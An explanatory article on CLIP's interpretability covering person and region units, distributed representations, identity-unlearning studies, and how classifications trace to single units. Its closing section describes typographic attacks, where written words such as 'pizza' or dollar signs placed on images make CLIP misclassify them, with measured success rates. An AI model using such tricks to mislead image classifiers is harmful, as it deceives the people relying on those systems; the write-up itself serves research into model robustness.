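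The microphone experiment gives information about recall, because half of a person's photographs lie above that person's median. In the invented collection, Trump's median would be about 10 standard deviations. But the real experiment used only clear photographs of people making speeches, which are probably easier to recognize than the average picture of Trump on the internet. The experiment cannot measure precision, which also depends on how common pictures of everyone else are.

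### Who gets a unit

Goh and colleagues found units for several other public and historical figures. A Jesus Christ unit responds to crosses, crowns of thorns, paintings of Jesus and his written name. A Hitler unit responds to his face and body, to Nazi symbols and documents, and to loosely related things such as German food. Lady Gaga and Barack Obama also have units, and the Obama unit responds more weakly to Michelle Obama. Jennifer Aniston has no unit of her own, but a unit for the television series *Friends* responds to her.

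Goh and colleagues explain these units by pointing out that captions for photographs of politicians and celebrities usually depend on who is in them, so recognising those people helps a network trained to match images with captions. They think that who gets a unit is partly chance, but that a person is more likely to get one the more often they appear in the training data and the more strongly people react to them. The team thinks there would probably have been a unit for Hillary Clinton too if OpenAI had collected the data in 2016 rather than 2019. In the models they studied, some units respond weakly to her but more strongly to other things.

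This is a plausible explanation for why Trump has a unit in every model, but it is based on impressions. Goh and colleagues do not report how often each person appears in the training data or how many people have units.

### Region units

Place units, which are easier to count than person units, respond to many things associated with a region, including the names of countries and cities, architecture, clothing, wildlife, local scripts, well-known public figures and the faces of the most common ethnic group. Many also respond to their region on a world map, even without labels. The responses seem strongest near distinctive coastlines, such as the Gulf of Carpentaria for Australia and the Gulf of Guinea for Africa. Units for smaller areas, such as New York or Israel and Palestine, may not respond to a world map at all.

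The regions vary greatly in size and sometimes lie inside one another. One unit covers the Northern Hemisphere and responds to bears, moose, conifer forests and the top third of a world map. Others cover the whole United States or just its West Coast. A larger region's unit does not always respond to places within that region. The Europe unit responds to the names of European cities, but the general United States unit usually stays inactive for an American city when a more specific unit, such as the West Coast one, covers it.

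This makes the United States unit less useful for detecting American scenes than its label suggests. It seems to represent something closer to "American, with no more specific region", so a researcher who relied on it alone would miss many pictures from California. Finding all the American images would require reading several units together.

The team estimated the number of region units by looking at the five printed words that activated each unit most. For 64 of RN50x4's 2,560 units, or 2.5%, all five were explicitly geographical, such as the names of countries, cities or currencies. The share in other CLIP models was between 2% and 4%. This test misses units whose top words are only implicitly regional, such as "hockey" for Canada, so the team also estimated how many units with fewer geographical words were regional. A conservative definition gave about 4% of the layer, or roughly 100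 units, and a more liberal one gave as much as 8%, or about 200.

It is hard to separate region units from other units because many units respond to a region only secondarily. A unit for entrepreneurship responds to California on a map, and a unit for cold responds to the Arctic. An "angel" unit responds to California and to the words "Los Angeles", apparently because of the name. Some of these associations are offensive, such as an immigration unit that responds to Latin America and a terrorism unit that responds to the Middle East. Goh and colleagues warn that a weak response to one map could be accidental, and suggest checking that the unit also responds to the region on other maps and to its place names.

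Even a clearly regional unit can have a doubtful label. The team calls one of RN50x4's three Africa units the East Africa unit, but the word that activates it most is "Ghana", which is in West Africa. They acknowledge lacking the cultural knowledge to appreciate the differences between the three units.

### Differences between models

The set of subjects with their own units changes from one CLIP model to another.

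| Subject | Units in the CLIP models that Goh and colleagues examined |
|---|---|
| Donald Trump | One in every model |
| Australia | One in every model |
| United Kingdom | One in some models; in others, apparently part of a Europe unit |
| Africa | Sometimes a single unit, sometimes several for different parts |

How common a place is in the training data does not seem to explain all of this variation, since Australia's unit is more reliable than the United Kingdom's. Goh and colleagues suggest that units vary more when a place fits naturally into a larger category. The United Kingdom can be grouped under Europe, but Australia is both a country and a continent, so it has no obvious larger category.

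"Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks" describes which people get a dedicated unit as stochastic, but its comparison of models cannot show how much is due to chance, because the models differ in size as well as in their random starting weights. Separating these causes would require training the same architecture several times on the same data and comparing the units.

The variation also shows why a missing unit is weak evidence that CLIP cannot represent something. A model without a United Kingdom unit would probably still recognise London. Only about 4% of RN50x4's region units are for Africa, which has about 20% of the world's land and 15% of its people, but Goh and colleagues caution against concluding that the model does not represent individual African countries. It may represent them with combinations of units.

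### People and places without a unit

Goh and colleagues state that the vast majority of people whom CLIP recognises have no unit of their own. CLIP represents them with combinations of units, which are often related to the person in meaning. In their example, the Trump unit responds to Mike Pence, though less strongly than to Trump, and this response helps to represent Pence.

CLIP's representation of Pence fits what Olah calls composition, a distributed code in which each unit means something on its own. A researcher could examine the units that respond to Pence and understand why each one does. San Francisco, which has no unit of its own, seems to be a harder case. OpenAI reported that CLIP could sometimes identify even the neighbourhood, such as Twin Peaks, in its researchers' own photographs. When the researchers tried to trace which units contributed to recognising the city, its representation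 did not seem to break down into meaningful parts such as "California" and "city".

OpenAI's researchers believe that the information is present in the activations as a direction or some more complex shape. A direction can put small weights on hundreds of units, in which case no short list of units would explain it. The evidence is informal, since OpenAI called its observations about San Francisco an anecdote and gave no accuracy figures for the city or details of the search.

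There is better evidence that CLIP's output contains detailed information about places. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* reports a test of how well CLIP could locate photographs from around the world. The guess for each photograph was the location of the most similar image, according to CLIP's embeddings, among a million reference images. The guess was within 25 kilometres of the right place for 32.9% of the photographs and within 1 kilometre for 13.9%. RN50x4 has only 100 to 200 region units, many of them for whole countries or continents, so it could not achieve this sort of precision by giving each city its own unit.

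Combinations of units can also carry associations that their parts don't suggest. Goh and colleagues added the units that respond to Russia on a map and found that the combination responded strongly to Pepe, a cartoon frog that white nationalists in the United States have used as a symbol. They suspect that the combination represents Russia as Americans see it.

### How many people CLIP can name

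Radford and colleagues tested how well CLIP could identify celebrities zero-shot by having it choose the right name from a list for photographs from CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces.

| Model | 100 names | 1,000 names | 2,000 names |
|---|---|---|---|
| RN50x4 | 52.8% | 38.1% | 37.3% |
| RN50x16 | 52.7% | 37.4% | 36.3% |
| RN50x64 | 56.4% | 39.5% | 38.4% |
| ViT-L/14 | 59.2% | 43.3% | 42.2% |

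Random guessing would give 1% accuracy on the shortest list and 0.05% on the longest. Doubling the list from 1,000 to 2,000 names lowered RN50x4's accuracy by less than one percentage point. Radford and colleagues found these results notable because CLIP had learned the names only from captions, though they did not consider them competitive with commercial systems for recognising celebrities.

These figures give a rough lower limit on the number of people RN50x4 can recognise. If the photographs were spread evenly over the 2,000 names, an accuracy of 37.3% would mean the model correctly named at least 746 people in at least one photograph each. One unit for each of them would take up 29% of the 2,560 units in the last block. That would be possible in principle, but it would leave much less room for emotions, places, brands, art styles, animals and other concepts. CelebA also includes only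 a small fraction of the people on the internet.

CLIP can also recognise people who appear very rarely in its training data. Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2022), in *Does CLIP Know My Face?*, developed a test of whether a model had learned to connect a person's face with their name. The test has four steps:

1. Collect up to 30 photographs of the person and a list of 1,000 possible names that includes the right one.
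2. Put each name into a template such as "a photo of" followed by the name, and let CLIP choose the best match for each photograph.
3. Take the name that CLIP chooses most often as its answer for that template.
4. Repeat this with 21 templates, and conclude that the person was in the training data if the answer is right for at least one of them.

They first applied the test to vision transformers that other researchers had trained on LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million pairs of images and captions. All 507 actors they had initially selected were in the collection, so they concentrated on 144 people who appeared fewer than 300 times, or less than once per million pairs. The test detected at least 69% of them on average in each of three models. In the largest model, it detected about three in five of the people with only 25 to 50 images. It produced no false positives, but only eight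 people in this part of the study were absent from the training data.

In a second experiment with a better control group, Hintersdorf and colleagues trained their own models on 2.8 million pairs, to which they had added images and names of 100 celebrities, and kept another 100 celebrities out. One of the architectures was the scaled-up ResNet-50 used in RN50x4. With 75 images per included person, the test detected more than 95% of the included celebrities and wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of the excluded ones, so the models were not simply guessing names from a person's sex or apparent ethnicity. With ten images per person, the test detected about two in three, and with a single image it detected about one in four in a vision transformer.

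The test is more lenient than a single identification, since only one of 21 templates has to be correct. It also examines only the model's output, not its units. But it would be strange for training to dedicate a whole unit to someone who appears in one picture out of 2.8 million. It seems more likely that the network recognises such people with units it already needs for other purposes.

Nobody has counted how many people CLIP could recognise. To illustrate with invented numbers, if 1% of 400 million captions named someone and each of these people appeared 50 times, there would be 80,000 people, or about 31 for each of the 2,560 units in RN50x4's last block.

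### What combinations can hold

Combinations of units could represent far more people than this. The number of different pairs that one can choose from 2,560 units is 2,560 × 2,559 / 2, or about 3.3 million. For sets of three, it is

2,560 × 2,559 × 2,558 / 6 = 2,792,926,720

or about 2.8 billion. That would be enough to give each of the 80,000 people in the example nearly 35,000 sets of their own. The calculation also treats each unit as simply on or off. Units can be active to different degrees, as the Trump unit is for Trump and Pence, which allows even more distinctions.

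In practice, CLIP can use only some of these sets. If one person activates three units and another activates three different ones, a picture of both activates six. Those six units contain 20 possible sets of three, only two of which correspond to people in the picture. The code therefore works best when few people appear at once and most sets do not stand for anyone. The contributing units are also often related to the person in meaning, so people from the same political circle or television series are likely to share several of them.

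CLIP does not need a unit for each person, because a few features can be combined in many ways. In principle, ten features that are each present or absent could distinguish 1,024 people, so the 746 people in the CelebA estimate do not require superposition. CLIP could represent each of them as a combination of ordinary features such as "politician", "grey hair" and "associated with Trump". To find out whether it does, researchers would have to examine the units and how later layers combine them, because the number of possible combinations does not show which kind of code CLIP uses.

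### Removing one person from CLIP

If one unit contained most of what CLIP had learned about a person, switching it off should stop CLIP from recognising that person, with little effect on its recognition of others. Researchers have developed several ways to remove people from CLIP, mainly to protect privacy, but the methods described here all change much more than one unit.

An early approach, *Defending Our Privacy With Backdoors* (Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues, 2023), retrained the entire text encoder until it gave a person's name nearly the same embedding as "a person". For the image encoder, the retraining moved the embeddings of the person's photographs towards a neutral target, such as the average embedding of many faces. The paper found faces much harder to remove than names, because photographs show a face from different angles and in different light.

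Cai, Tan and Asif (2024), in *Targeted Unlearning with Single Layer Unlearning Gradient*, showed that changing one layer can be enough to unlearn a person. They first calculated how each weight would have to change to make the person's photographs match their captions less well. Then they looked for a layer where this change would be large relative to the existing weights but would have little effect on how well other images matched their captions. Finally, they changed that layer's weights in the calculated direction and searched for the right step size.

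In a CLIP vision transformer, this reduced top-choice accuracy for the targeted people from 73% to 0%. Accuracy on ImageNet barely changed, from 60.1% to 60.0%, but accuracy on a set of 100 celebrities fell from 61.4% to 58.3%. If each celebrity had a similar number of photographs, losing the target would explain less than one percentage point of that drop, so the intervention probably also made other people harder to recognise.

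A layer is much larger than a unit. For Elon Musk, the method chose an attention layer's output matrix in the smaller transformers, ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16, which has about 590,000 weights (768 × 768). In ViT-L/14 it chose the first half of an MLP layer, which feeds 4,096 hidden units, and in an even larger model it chose a layer in the text encoder. The choice also depended on the person. In ViT-B/32, the method chose a later layer for Mark Zuckerberg and for Taylor Swift than for Musk.

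These layers are not necessarily where CLIP stores the people in question. When Cai and colleagues picked a layer at random, they could still reduce the top-choice accuracy for the target to zero, though ImageNet accuracy then fell to 33.4%. Recognizing a person depends on many layers in sequence, so damage to almost any of them can prevent it. The choice of layer mainly determines how much else breaks. Cai and colleagues also caution that the person may not be completely gone, because an attacker might be able to recover the information.

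Their method did not do noticeably less damage when the person removed has a unit in some CLIP models. They also removed ten celebrities, one at a time, from the CLIP image encoder of LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images. LLaVA's score on a general benchmark fell from 63.0% to 55.6% when they removed Lady Gaga, the largest drop of the ten, but only to 61.1% when they removed Barack Obama. LLaVA uses a vision transformer, and Goh and colleagues described units from ResNets, so these results do not show what would happen if someone switched off the Lady Gaga unit.

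More recently, Shi, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *IREU*, tried to find the parts of an embedding that carry identity, using a ViT-L/14 image encoder that supplies faces to a portrait generator. They replaced the face in a photograph with someone else's, compared the embeddings of the two versions, and selected the 40% of coordinates that had changed most. They then retrained the encoder to shift the target person's embedding along those coordinates while leaving other people's embeddings unchanged.

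After this treatment, the generator's portraits of the target had almost no similarity to the real person, scoring 0.01 on a face-recognition measure. Portraits of other people scored 0.55. When Shi and colleagues changed all coordinates instead, the score for other people fell to 0.14. The selection was fairly stable. Across ten different replacement faces, the selected coordinates overlapped by about 70% on average, compared with 40% for random selections.

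This is good evidence that no single coordinate carries a person's identity, but it does not rule out that a single direction does. The coordinates of a transformer's embedding have no special status in the architecture, so a direction could lie at any angle to them. For a direction chosen at random, the largest 40% of its coordinates account for about 87% of its squared length. Identity could therefore lie along one direction and still seem spread across hundreds of coordinates. The 70% overlap suggests that some coordinates matter more than others for faces in general, consistent with the mild preference for certain axes that researchers have observed in other transformers.

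In *Counterfactual Feature Steering for Adjacency-Preserving Identity Unlearning*, Shivam, Adjeroh and colleagues (2026) looked for such a direction in the CLIP text encoder of the image generator Stable Diffusion. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the encoder's activations and selected the features that were much more active when a prompt named the target. They built one direction for each position in the prompt from the average differences in these features. Their method measures how far a prompt's features lie along each direction and subtracts that amount, or a chosen fraction of it.

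Shivam and colleagues worry that removing one person's direction also affects related people. Suppose, for illustration, that a prompt about Barack Obama scores 3 along his direction and a prompt about Joe Biden scores 0.5. At full strength, their method reduces both scores to zero. The Biden prompt changes less, but it loses whatever it shares with the Obama prompt along that direction. An older method that subtracts the same fixed amount from every prompt would change both equally. In tests with prompts about 100 celebrities, their method struck the best balance between removing the target and preserving others among the methods they compared. Even after the autoencoder separated the activations into more specific features, they used a group of features for each person rather than one. These results concern names in the text encoder and may not apply to faces in the image encoder.

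The study that comes closest to switching off individual units concerns cultures and uses a different kind of model. *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) examined the language-model part of three systems that answer questions about images. For 25 cultural groups, the researchers switched off the neurons that responded to each group. This reduced accuracy on questions about that culture but largely preserved it for others, while switching off random neurons had little effect. Like CLIP's region units, these neurons are specific to part of the world, but the researchers removed them in sets, so the result does not show that any one of them was essential.

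A direct test for people, which none of these studies ran, would be to set the Trump unit in RN50x4 to zero and measure how often CLIP could still name him.

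## How CLIP's classifications use single units

A unit can seem meaningful from the images that activate it most and still have little effect on what CLIP does. So Goh and colleagues also examined which units a classifier relies on when it classifies a picture as showing a magpie or a jealous face.

### Three units per class

Linear probes, which faceted feature visualization uses to recognise a theme, can also sort images into many categories. The probe learns one weight per unit for each category and picks the category with the highest weighted sum. The last block of RN50x4 has 2,560 units, so a full probe for ImageNet's 1,000 categories has about 2.6 million weights. A sparse probe sets most of these to zero. Goh and colleagues trained one that used only three units per category on average, which leaves about 3,000 nonzero weights, or 0.1% of the total.

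The right category was among this probe's five best guesses for 56.4% of images (its top-5 accuracy), compared with 0.5% for random guessing. Radford and colleagues report that a full probe on RN50x4 gets 78.2% of images right with its first guess alone. Its top-5 accuracy must be at least that high, so limiting each category to three units lowers top-5 accuracy by at least 21.8 percentage points, and probably by much more. The comparison is rough because the two probes may not have used exactly the same layer.

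Many units in the sparse probe count as evidence for a whole group of categories. A bird unit supports bald eagle, magpie, albatross and stork, and a dog unit supports Siberian husky and Border collie. A string-instrument unit supports guitar, violin and banjo, but also plectrum, which is not an instrument. ImageNet takes its categories from WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy, with Labrador retriever under canine, canine under mammal and mammal under animal. The units roughly follow this hierarchy, with exceptions such as an underwater unit that groups categories by their setting.

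This grouping helps explain why three units can classify images so well and where they fail. A dog unit rules out most ImageNet classes, but more than a hundred classes are dog breeds, and the one or two remaining units can rarely identify the right breed. This matters less for top-5 accuracy, which only requires the right breed to be among five guesses.

The hierarchy surprised Goh and colleagues because nobody had trained CLIP on it. WordNet partly influenced the training data, since Radford and colleagues included its entries among the 500,000 search terms they used to collect images and captions. But the search terms did not specify that a husky is a kind of dog. CLIP could have learned that from the captions, since people often write "dog" whatever the breed.

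The sparse probe shows that a few units contain a lot of information about ImageNet's categories. It cannot show that CLIP uses them this way when it classifies images, because the researchers trained the probe's weights on labelled photographs, while the weights CLIP uses come from text.

### How a prompt becomes a weight on each unit

Radford and colleagues describe the text encoder as a network that generates the weights of a linear classifier. They treat each training step as a new classification problem with 32,768 categories, one per caption, and a single example of each. Using the generated weights and no labelled examples, the best CLIP model classified ImageNet images about as accurately as a probe trained on 16 labelled photographs per category. RN50x4 reached 65.8% on ImageNet, also without labelled examples.

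These weights apply to the final embedding, whose coordinates have no special status. Goh and colleagues traced them back to the units with an approximation, which uses the following symbols:

- xᵢ is the list of 2,560 activations at position i of the grid, after the last ReLU.
- aᵢ is the share of attention that the pooling layer gives to position i. The shares add up to 1.
- M is the matrix that turns 2,560 activations into an embedding of 640 numbers. It combines the pooling layer's value and output matrices.
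- I and T are the image and text embeddings.

The image embedding is then

I = M(a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + …)

This is not linear in the activations, because the shares also depend on the image. But suppose that every position has the same activations, x. Since the shares add up to 1, the weighted average is also x, whatever the shares are, and I = Mx. The real layer has several attention heads, each with its own shares and its own matrix, but under the same assumption their matrices add up to a single M. (This leaves out constants that are the same for every image.) The dot product in CLIP's score becomes

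I·T = (Mx)·T = x·(MᵀT) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₂₅₆₀x₂₅₆₀

where the numbered x's now stand for the activations of individual units and w = MᵀT is a list of 2,560 weights, one for each. Goh and colleagues write this as xᵀWT, with W for Mᵀ, and call it bilinear because it is linear in the image's activations and in the text embedding separately. The full score, or logit, also divides by the lengths of the two embeddings. For a given image, dividing by the image's length affects all prompts equally and does not change which one wins.

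In an invented example with three units and an embedding of two numbers, the text embedding is (0.8, 0.6) for "albatross" and (0, −1) for "violin".

| Unit | What it adds to the embedding per unit of activation | Activation | Weight for "albatross" | Weight for "violin" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | (1, 0) | 2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Water | (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | 0.96 | −0.8 |
| Strings | (0, −1) | 0 | −0.6 | 1 |

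Each weight is the dot product of the unit's entry in the second column with the text embedding. The total for "albatross" is 2 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.96 = 2.56, and the total for "violin" is −0.8. Computing the image embedding first gives the same result. The image embedding is (2.6, 0.8), and its dot product with the text embedding for "albatross", (0.8, 0.6), is 2.56.

Goh and colleagues also used the formula in reverse, fixing a unit and searching for the text that would raise its score most. The search produced a string beginning with "omg!" for a unit that responds to shocked faces, and a phrase about inmates for one that responds to jails. They picked these examples from a set of 28, so typical results may be less clear.

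A prompt cannot be as selective as the sparse probe because it supplies only 640 numbers, too few to set 2,560 weights independently. In general, it can make at most 639 of the weights exactly zero, which leaves more than 1,900 units with some weight, though many of these weights could be tiny. If CLIP's own classifications depend on just a few units, those units must have much larger weights and activations than the rest.

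The approximation, which gives each unit a single direction in the embedding, is fairly accurate. When Bu and Gandelsman imposed this restriction on RN50x16, its ImageNet accuracy fell by about four percentage points. In RN50x64, the largest of CLIP's ResNets, accuracy fell from 73.9% to 71.0%.

Bu and Gandelsman also tested how many units CLIP needs by keeping the contributions of the most important ones and replacing all others with their averages over many images. RN50x16 has 3,072 units in its last block and 48 attention heads, which makes 147,456 pairs of a unit and a head. Keeping the top 10% of units (307) gave an accuracy nearly 38 percentage points lower than keeping the top 10% of pairs, although both leave about 14,700 pairs. Keeping 20% of the pairs lowered accuracy by only about 5 points compared with the intact model. Much of CLIP's accuracy therefore depends on particular pairs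 spread across many units, rather than on a small set of whole units. The classification of each image could still depend on only a few units, since they kept the same set for every image, and 307 units may be too few to cover a thousand categories.

### Jealousy as success plus grumpy

English has many more words for emotions than CLIP has emotion units. Goh and colleagues used the bilinear formula to find out how CLIP copes with the others:

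1. They put each word from a list of common emotions into three templates, such as "i am feeling" followed by the word.
2. They calculated the 2,560 weights for each prompt.
3. They trained a sparse classifier to tell from these weights which emotion the prompt named, and noted which units it relied on.
4. They removed units that respond to bigrams (short sequences of letters or words) by hand.

The results look like small equations.

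| Emotion | Units |
|---|---|
| Jealous | success + grumpy |
| Bored | relaxed + grumpy |
| Intimate | soft smile + heart − sick |
| Surprised | celebration + shock |

A made-up example shows composition in Olah's sense. Suppose every weight in the table is 1, and a picture of someone scowling at a colleague's trophy activates the success unit at 3, the grumpy unit at 2 and the relaxed unit at 0. "Jealous" then scores 3 + 2 = 5 and "bored" scores 0 + 2 = 2. If the person smiles instead and the grumpy unit falls to 0, "jealous" drops to 3.

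The equations would omit a unit with a large weight for every emotion, such as one for faces in general, because the classifier in step 3 selects units that distinguish one emotion word from the others. The equations also describe what CLIP associates with a word, which may have little to do with how the emotion looks. The equation for "embarrassed" includes a unit for the years 2000 to 2012, the one for "confident" includes a unit for overweight people, and the one for "pressured" includes a unit for Asian culture.

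Because the formula is approximate, Goh and colleagues checked the equations in the real network. They ran CLIP on a blank image, artificially raised the activation of the top unit in each equation, and confirmed that the score for the emotion word went up. This is a causal test, and it includes the attention and the division by length that the formula simplifies. (Writing can have a similar effect from outside the network, as when dollar signs activate the finance unit and CLIP labels a dog a piggy bank.)

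But the test is easy to pass. For jealousy it involved only one of the two units, and the formula works best when an image has nearly the same content everywhere, as a blank image does. The test also shows only that raising the unit is enough to raise the score. Testing whether CLIP depends on the unit would mean switching it off, which Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt have tried with neurons in CLIP's transformers. Finally, raising the activations along any direction less than 90 degrees from the prompt's weights would also increase the dot product, whether or not that direction means anything to a person.

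### Would other axes do as well?

That last problem affects the whole analysis, because after the last ReLU the activations pass only through matrices, which can use any direction as easily as a single unit. If the activations were rotated, the matrices could be changed to compensate, just as they can in the final embedding. The prompt's weights would rotate too, and the total would stay the same. Splitting a score into contributions from units is therefore one of infinitely many equally exact ways to split it.

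For example, rotating the axes of the success and grumpy units by 45 degrees makes one new axis an equal mixture of both. The weights for "jealous" change from (1, 1) to (1.41, 0), and the activations from (3, 2) to (3.54, −0.71). The score is still 5, but it now comes from a single axis, so "jealous" has become simpler. However, "bored" now needs three axes instead of two, and the word "grumpy" needs two instead of one. In total, the three words need five weights with the original units and six with the rotated axes. The argument for units therefore depends on many concepts together, not on any single equation.

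The sparse probe involves many concepts, and its success depends on the axes. A common way to make a probe sparse is to penalise the sum of the absolute values of its weights. For weights of (1, 0) this sum is 1, but if the axes are rotated by 45 degrees, the same direction has weights of (0.71, 0.71) and the sum is 1.41. If a few units can identify a category, this suggests the features useful for recognising it lie close to the units' axes.

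The accuracy of a full probe says nothing about this. Radford and colleagues penalised the sum of squared weights, which a rotation does not change, so their probe would in principle reach the same 78.2% on rotated activations. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, proved a related result about classifiers that first score an image on a list of concepts. They replaced the concepts with k random directions in a layer of d units, and showed that a linear classifier on those k scores can imitate any linear classifier on the original units, with weights v, to within an expected squared error of at most

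λ(1 − k/d)|v|²

where λ is the largest variance of the activations along any direction. The error reaches zero when k equals d. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, showed that even fewer random directions are enough if the activations occupy only a small part of the space, and that meaningless random concepts can achieve competitive accuracy in practice. Srivastava and colleagues therefore recommend comparing sets of concepts while limiting how many of them each decision can use.

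The corresponding test for CLIP would multiply RN50x4's activations by a random rotation matrix, train a new probe with three weights per category, and repeat this with several rotations. Nobody appears to have published it. The outcomes would mean different things:

- If accuracy fell far below 56.4%, the units would carry information about ImageNet's categories more economically than random directions do, which would be good evidence that features align with them.
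- If accuracy stayed about the same, the sparse probe's success would be no evidence for units, since any 2,560 axes at right angles would do.
- If accuracy fell only slightly, the features would probably be partly aligned, with many categories relying on directions between the units.

A large fall seems most likely. If the ideal weights for a category pointed in an arbitrary direction, the three best axes of a random basis would account for only about 1.4% of that direction's squared length. Real activations are correlated, though, so three random axes could be more useful to a probe than this figure suggests. Even a large fall would not rule out that a carefully chosen rotation could outperform the units.

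Experiments with language models are a reason not to assume the result. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) compared trained sparse autoencoders with versions whose important parts they fixed at random values or kept close to random starting values. On a test of how well individual features match concepts, the restricted versions scored 0.69 and the trained ones 0.72. However, these autoencoders had 32 times as many features as the layer had dimensions, so random features had many more chances to resemble a concept than the axes of a rotated CLIP layer would.

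Other directions in CLIP also appear to allow sparse descriptions. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024) describes a method that rewrites each image embedding as a mixture of a few directions that correspond to words. With about three words per image, an existing probe scored 0.96 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, compared with 0.97 on the original embeddings. This is an easier kind of sparsity than the ImageNet probe's, because the words can differ from image to image, whereas that probe uses the same units for every image of a category.

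Rotation tests on other networks mostly suggest that the axes matter. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, randomly rotated the layers of a small image classifier, froze them, and retrained the layers that followed. Accuracy fell substantially, about as much as if the frozen layers had never been trained. But they rotated the values before the ReLU, which then set negative values to zero along the wrong axes and destroyed information. A rotation after the last ReLU in CLIP would not destroy any information. Their result therefore supports the idea that ReLU makes features more likely to align with units, but it doesn't show how well they align in CLIP.

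Another approach is to match the units of two trained networks and see whether the match gets worse as one is gradually rotated. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) reports that the axes of image classifiers match better than chance, even across different architectures and training data. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) found that the original axes of language models match better than randomly rotated axes but worse than the best possible alignment in nearly every comparison. If CLIP is similar, its units would also match better than random axes but not as well as the best available ones.

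The closest evidence from CLIP itself comes from *Interpreting CLIP* (Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2023), which measured the kurtosis of the final embeddings of many CLIP models, including ResNets. Kurtosis is high when a few coordinates are much larger than the rest. It is about 3 if the values follow a bell curve, and about 638 if only one coordinate out of 640 differs from zero. Most of the CLIP models whose broad training data makes them robust to unusual images had values far above 3, so some axes stand out in their embeddings, although CLIP's loss does not encourage this. But the paper also found that the features in these embeddings were highly polysemantic, so an axis can stand out without representing a single concept.

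## Typographic attacks and what they reveal about units

Writing `$$$` across a photograph of a dog can make CLIP label it a piggy bank. This is a typographic attack, in which someone adds words or symbols to a scene or image so that a model classifies it by the writing. OpenAI attributed this error to unit 1330, the finance unit, which responds to both piggy banks and strings of dollar signs. If the explanation is right, one multimodal unit can change what CLIP recognises in a picture. But added writing changes the activations of many units at once, so the attack might succeed even if unit 1330 plays no special part.

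The idea for typographic attacks came from observing CLIP's behaviour rather than from studying its units. According to the contribution notes of *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Alec Radford first noticed that CLIP was learning to read, and he proposed the attacks once it became clear that CLIP used text to classify images.

### From dollar signs to the wrong label

The attack works through the same weighted sum as an ordinary classification. The dollar signs increase the finance unit's activation at the positions they cover in RN50x4's grid of 81 positions. Piggy banks also activate this unit, so its weight for "piggy bank" should be high.

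A little writing can outweigh a dog that covers much more of the image. As an invented example, suppose the dog covers 40 of 81 positions and activates a dog unit at 3 in each, while dollar signs cover 12 positions and activate the finance unit at 15 in each. If the pooling layer gives every position equal attention, the dog unit averages 40 × 3 / 81 = 1.48 and the finance unit averages 12 × 15 / 81 = 2.22. If each unit has a weight of 1 for its own category and 0 for the other, "piggy bank" wins by 2.22 to 1.48, even though the writing hasn't removed any evidence for a dog.

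Goh and colleagues tested a typographic attack on a photograph of a Chihuahua. Before the attack, the classifier's nine leading guesses were all dog breeds, with Chihuahua first at 17.5%. After they printed the word "pizza" on the photograph eight times, pizza rose to 83.7% and Chihuahua fell to 1.5%. Pretzel came second at 2%, and broccoli and hot dog were also among the leading guesses. Pretzel had been at 1.9% or less before the attack, so its odds relative to Chihuahua rose at least twelvefold, although they had not written "pretzel" on the photograph. Part of the change may have come from the lettering covering the dog. But the word "pizza" also seems to have activated features for food in general, which fits the view that CLIP's units represent topics.

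Earlier physical attacks on image classifiers needed more preparation. An adversarial patch, for example, is a sticker with a pattern that a computer has optimised to make a network misclassify an image, perhaps as a toaster. A typographic attack works only on models that can read, but it requires only pen and paper and no access to the model, and Goh and colleagues point out that a six-year-old could carry one out.

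### How often the attacks succeed

To measure how often typographic attacks succeed, Goh and colleagues took 1,000 images from ImageNet's validation set and printed the attack text on each in the same style of lettering, at the same eight arbitrarily chosen positions. Without any added text, the model classified 74.2% of the images correctly. An attack counted as successful if it changed the model's first guess to the target category.

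| Target category | Added text | How the team found the text | Pixels changed | Success on linear probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waste container | "trash" | Inspecting units | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| Great white shark | "shark" | Searching category names | 8.33% | 62.2% |
| Siamese cat | "meow" | Inspecting units | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| Piggy bank | Dollar signs | Inspecting units | 6.99% | 36.4% |

Elsewhere, the article gives a success rate of 97% for the best attacks, slightly above the highest figure in the table. Chelsea Voss, who ran these tests, also confirmed that the attacks work on CLIP's zero-shot classifier, but the table's rates are for linear probes only.

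The team chose these texts because they were effective, so the rates do not show how often an arbitrary word would succeed. It found some by looking at units that seemed sensitive to particular words, and others by searching all of ImageNet's category names for short ones that worked on their own.

The attacks' success on linear probes is better evidence for a shared code than success in zero-shot classification would be. In a zero-shot test, the word "pizza" can appear in both the picture and the prompt, so CLIP could match the two using features that respond only to writing. A linear probe has no prompt and learns its weights from labelled photographs, so writing can change its answer only through features that helped classify those photographs. Some of these features could still respond only to writing, since a photograph of a waste container may show the word "trash". But few photographs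 of Siamese cats contain the word "meow", so the 46.5% for that attack may be stronger evidence for a shared code than the 95.4% for "trash".

The wording and the lettering both matter. Noever and Noever (2021), in *Reading Isn't Believing*, tried many variations, each on one or a few pictures:

- The label "bee" on a Granny Smith apple made CLIP classify the apple as a bee with more than 98% confidence.
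- The label "beetle", which was not one of the available answers, also produced "bee". The first three letters of "beetle" spell "bee", so CLIP may have relied on the spelling rather than on the meaning.
- A small "bike" on a photograph of a Model T Ford lowered CLIP's confidence without changing its answer, but larger labels such as "oxcart" did change it.
- The words "meat loaf" on an empty crossword puzzle changed the answer. With many other words in the background, they had to be larger to have the same effect.

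These are single demonstrations without success rates, but they suggest that the writing has to be legible and prominent relative to the rest of the picture.

### Colour words and colours

In the Stroop test from psychology, people see the name of a colour printed in a different colour and have to name the ink colour. They are slower and make more mistakes than when the word and ink match. The test suits CLIP because both answers are colours and both come from the same part of the image. Goh and colleagues tried it on CLIP with zero-shot classification and found a very high error rate.

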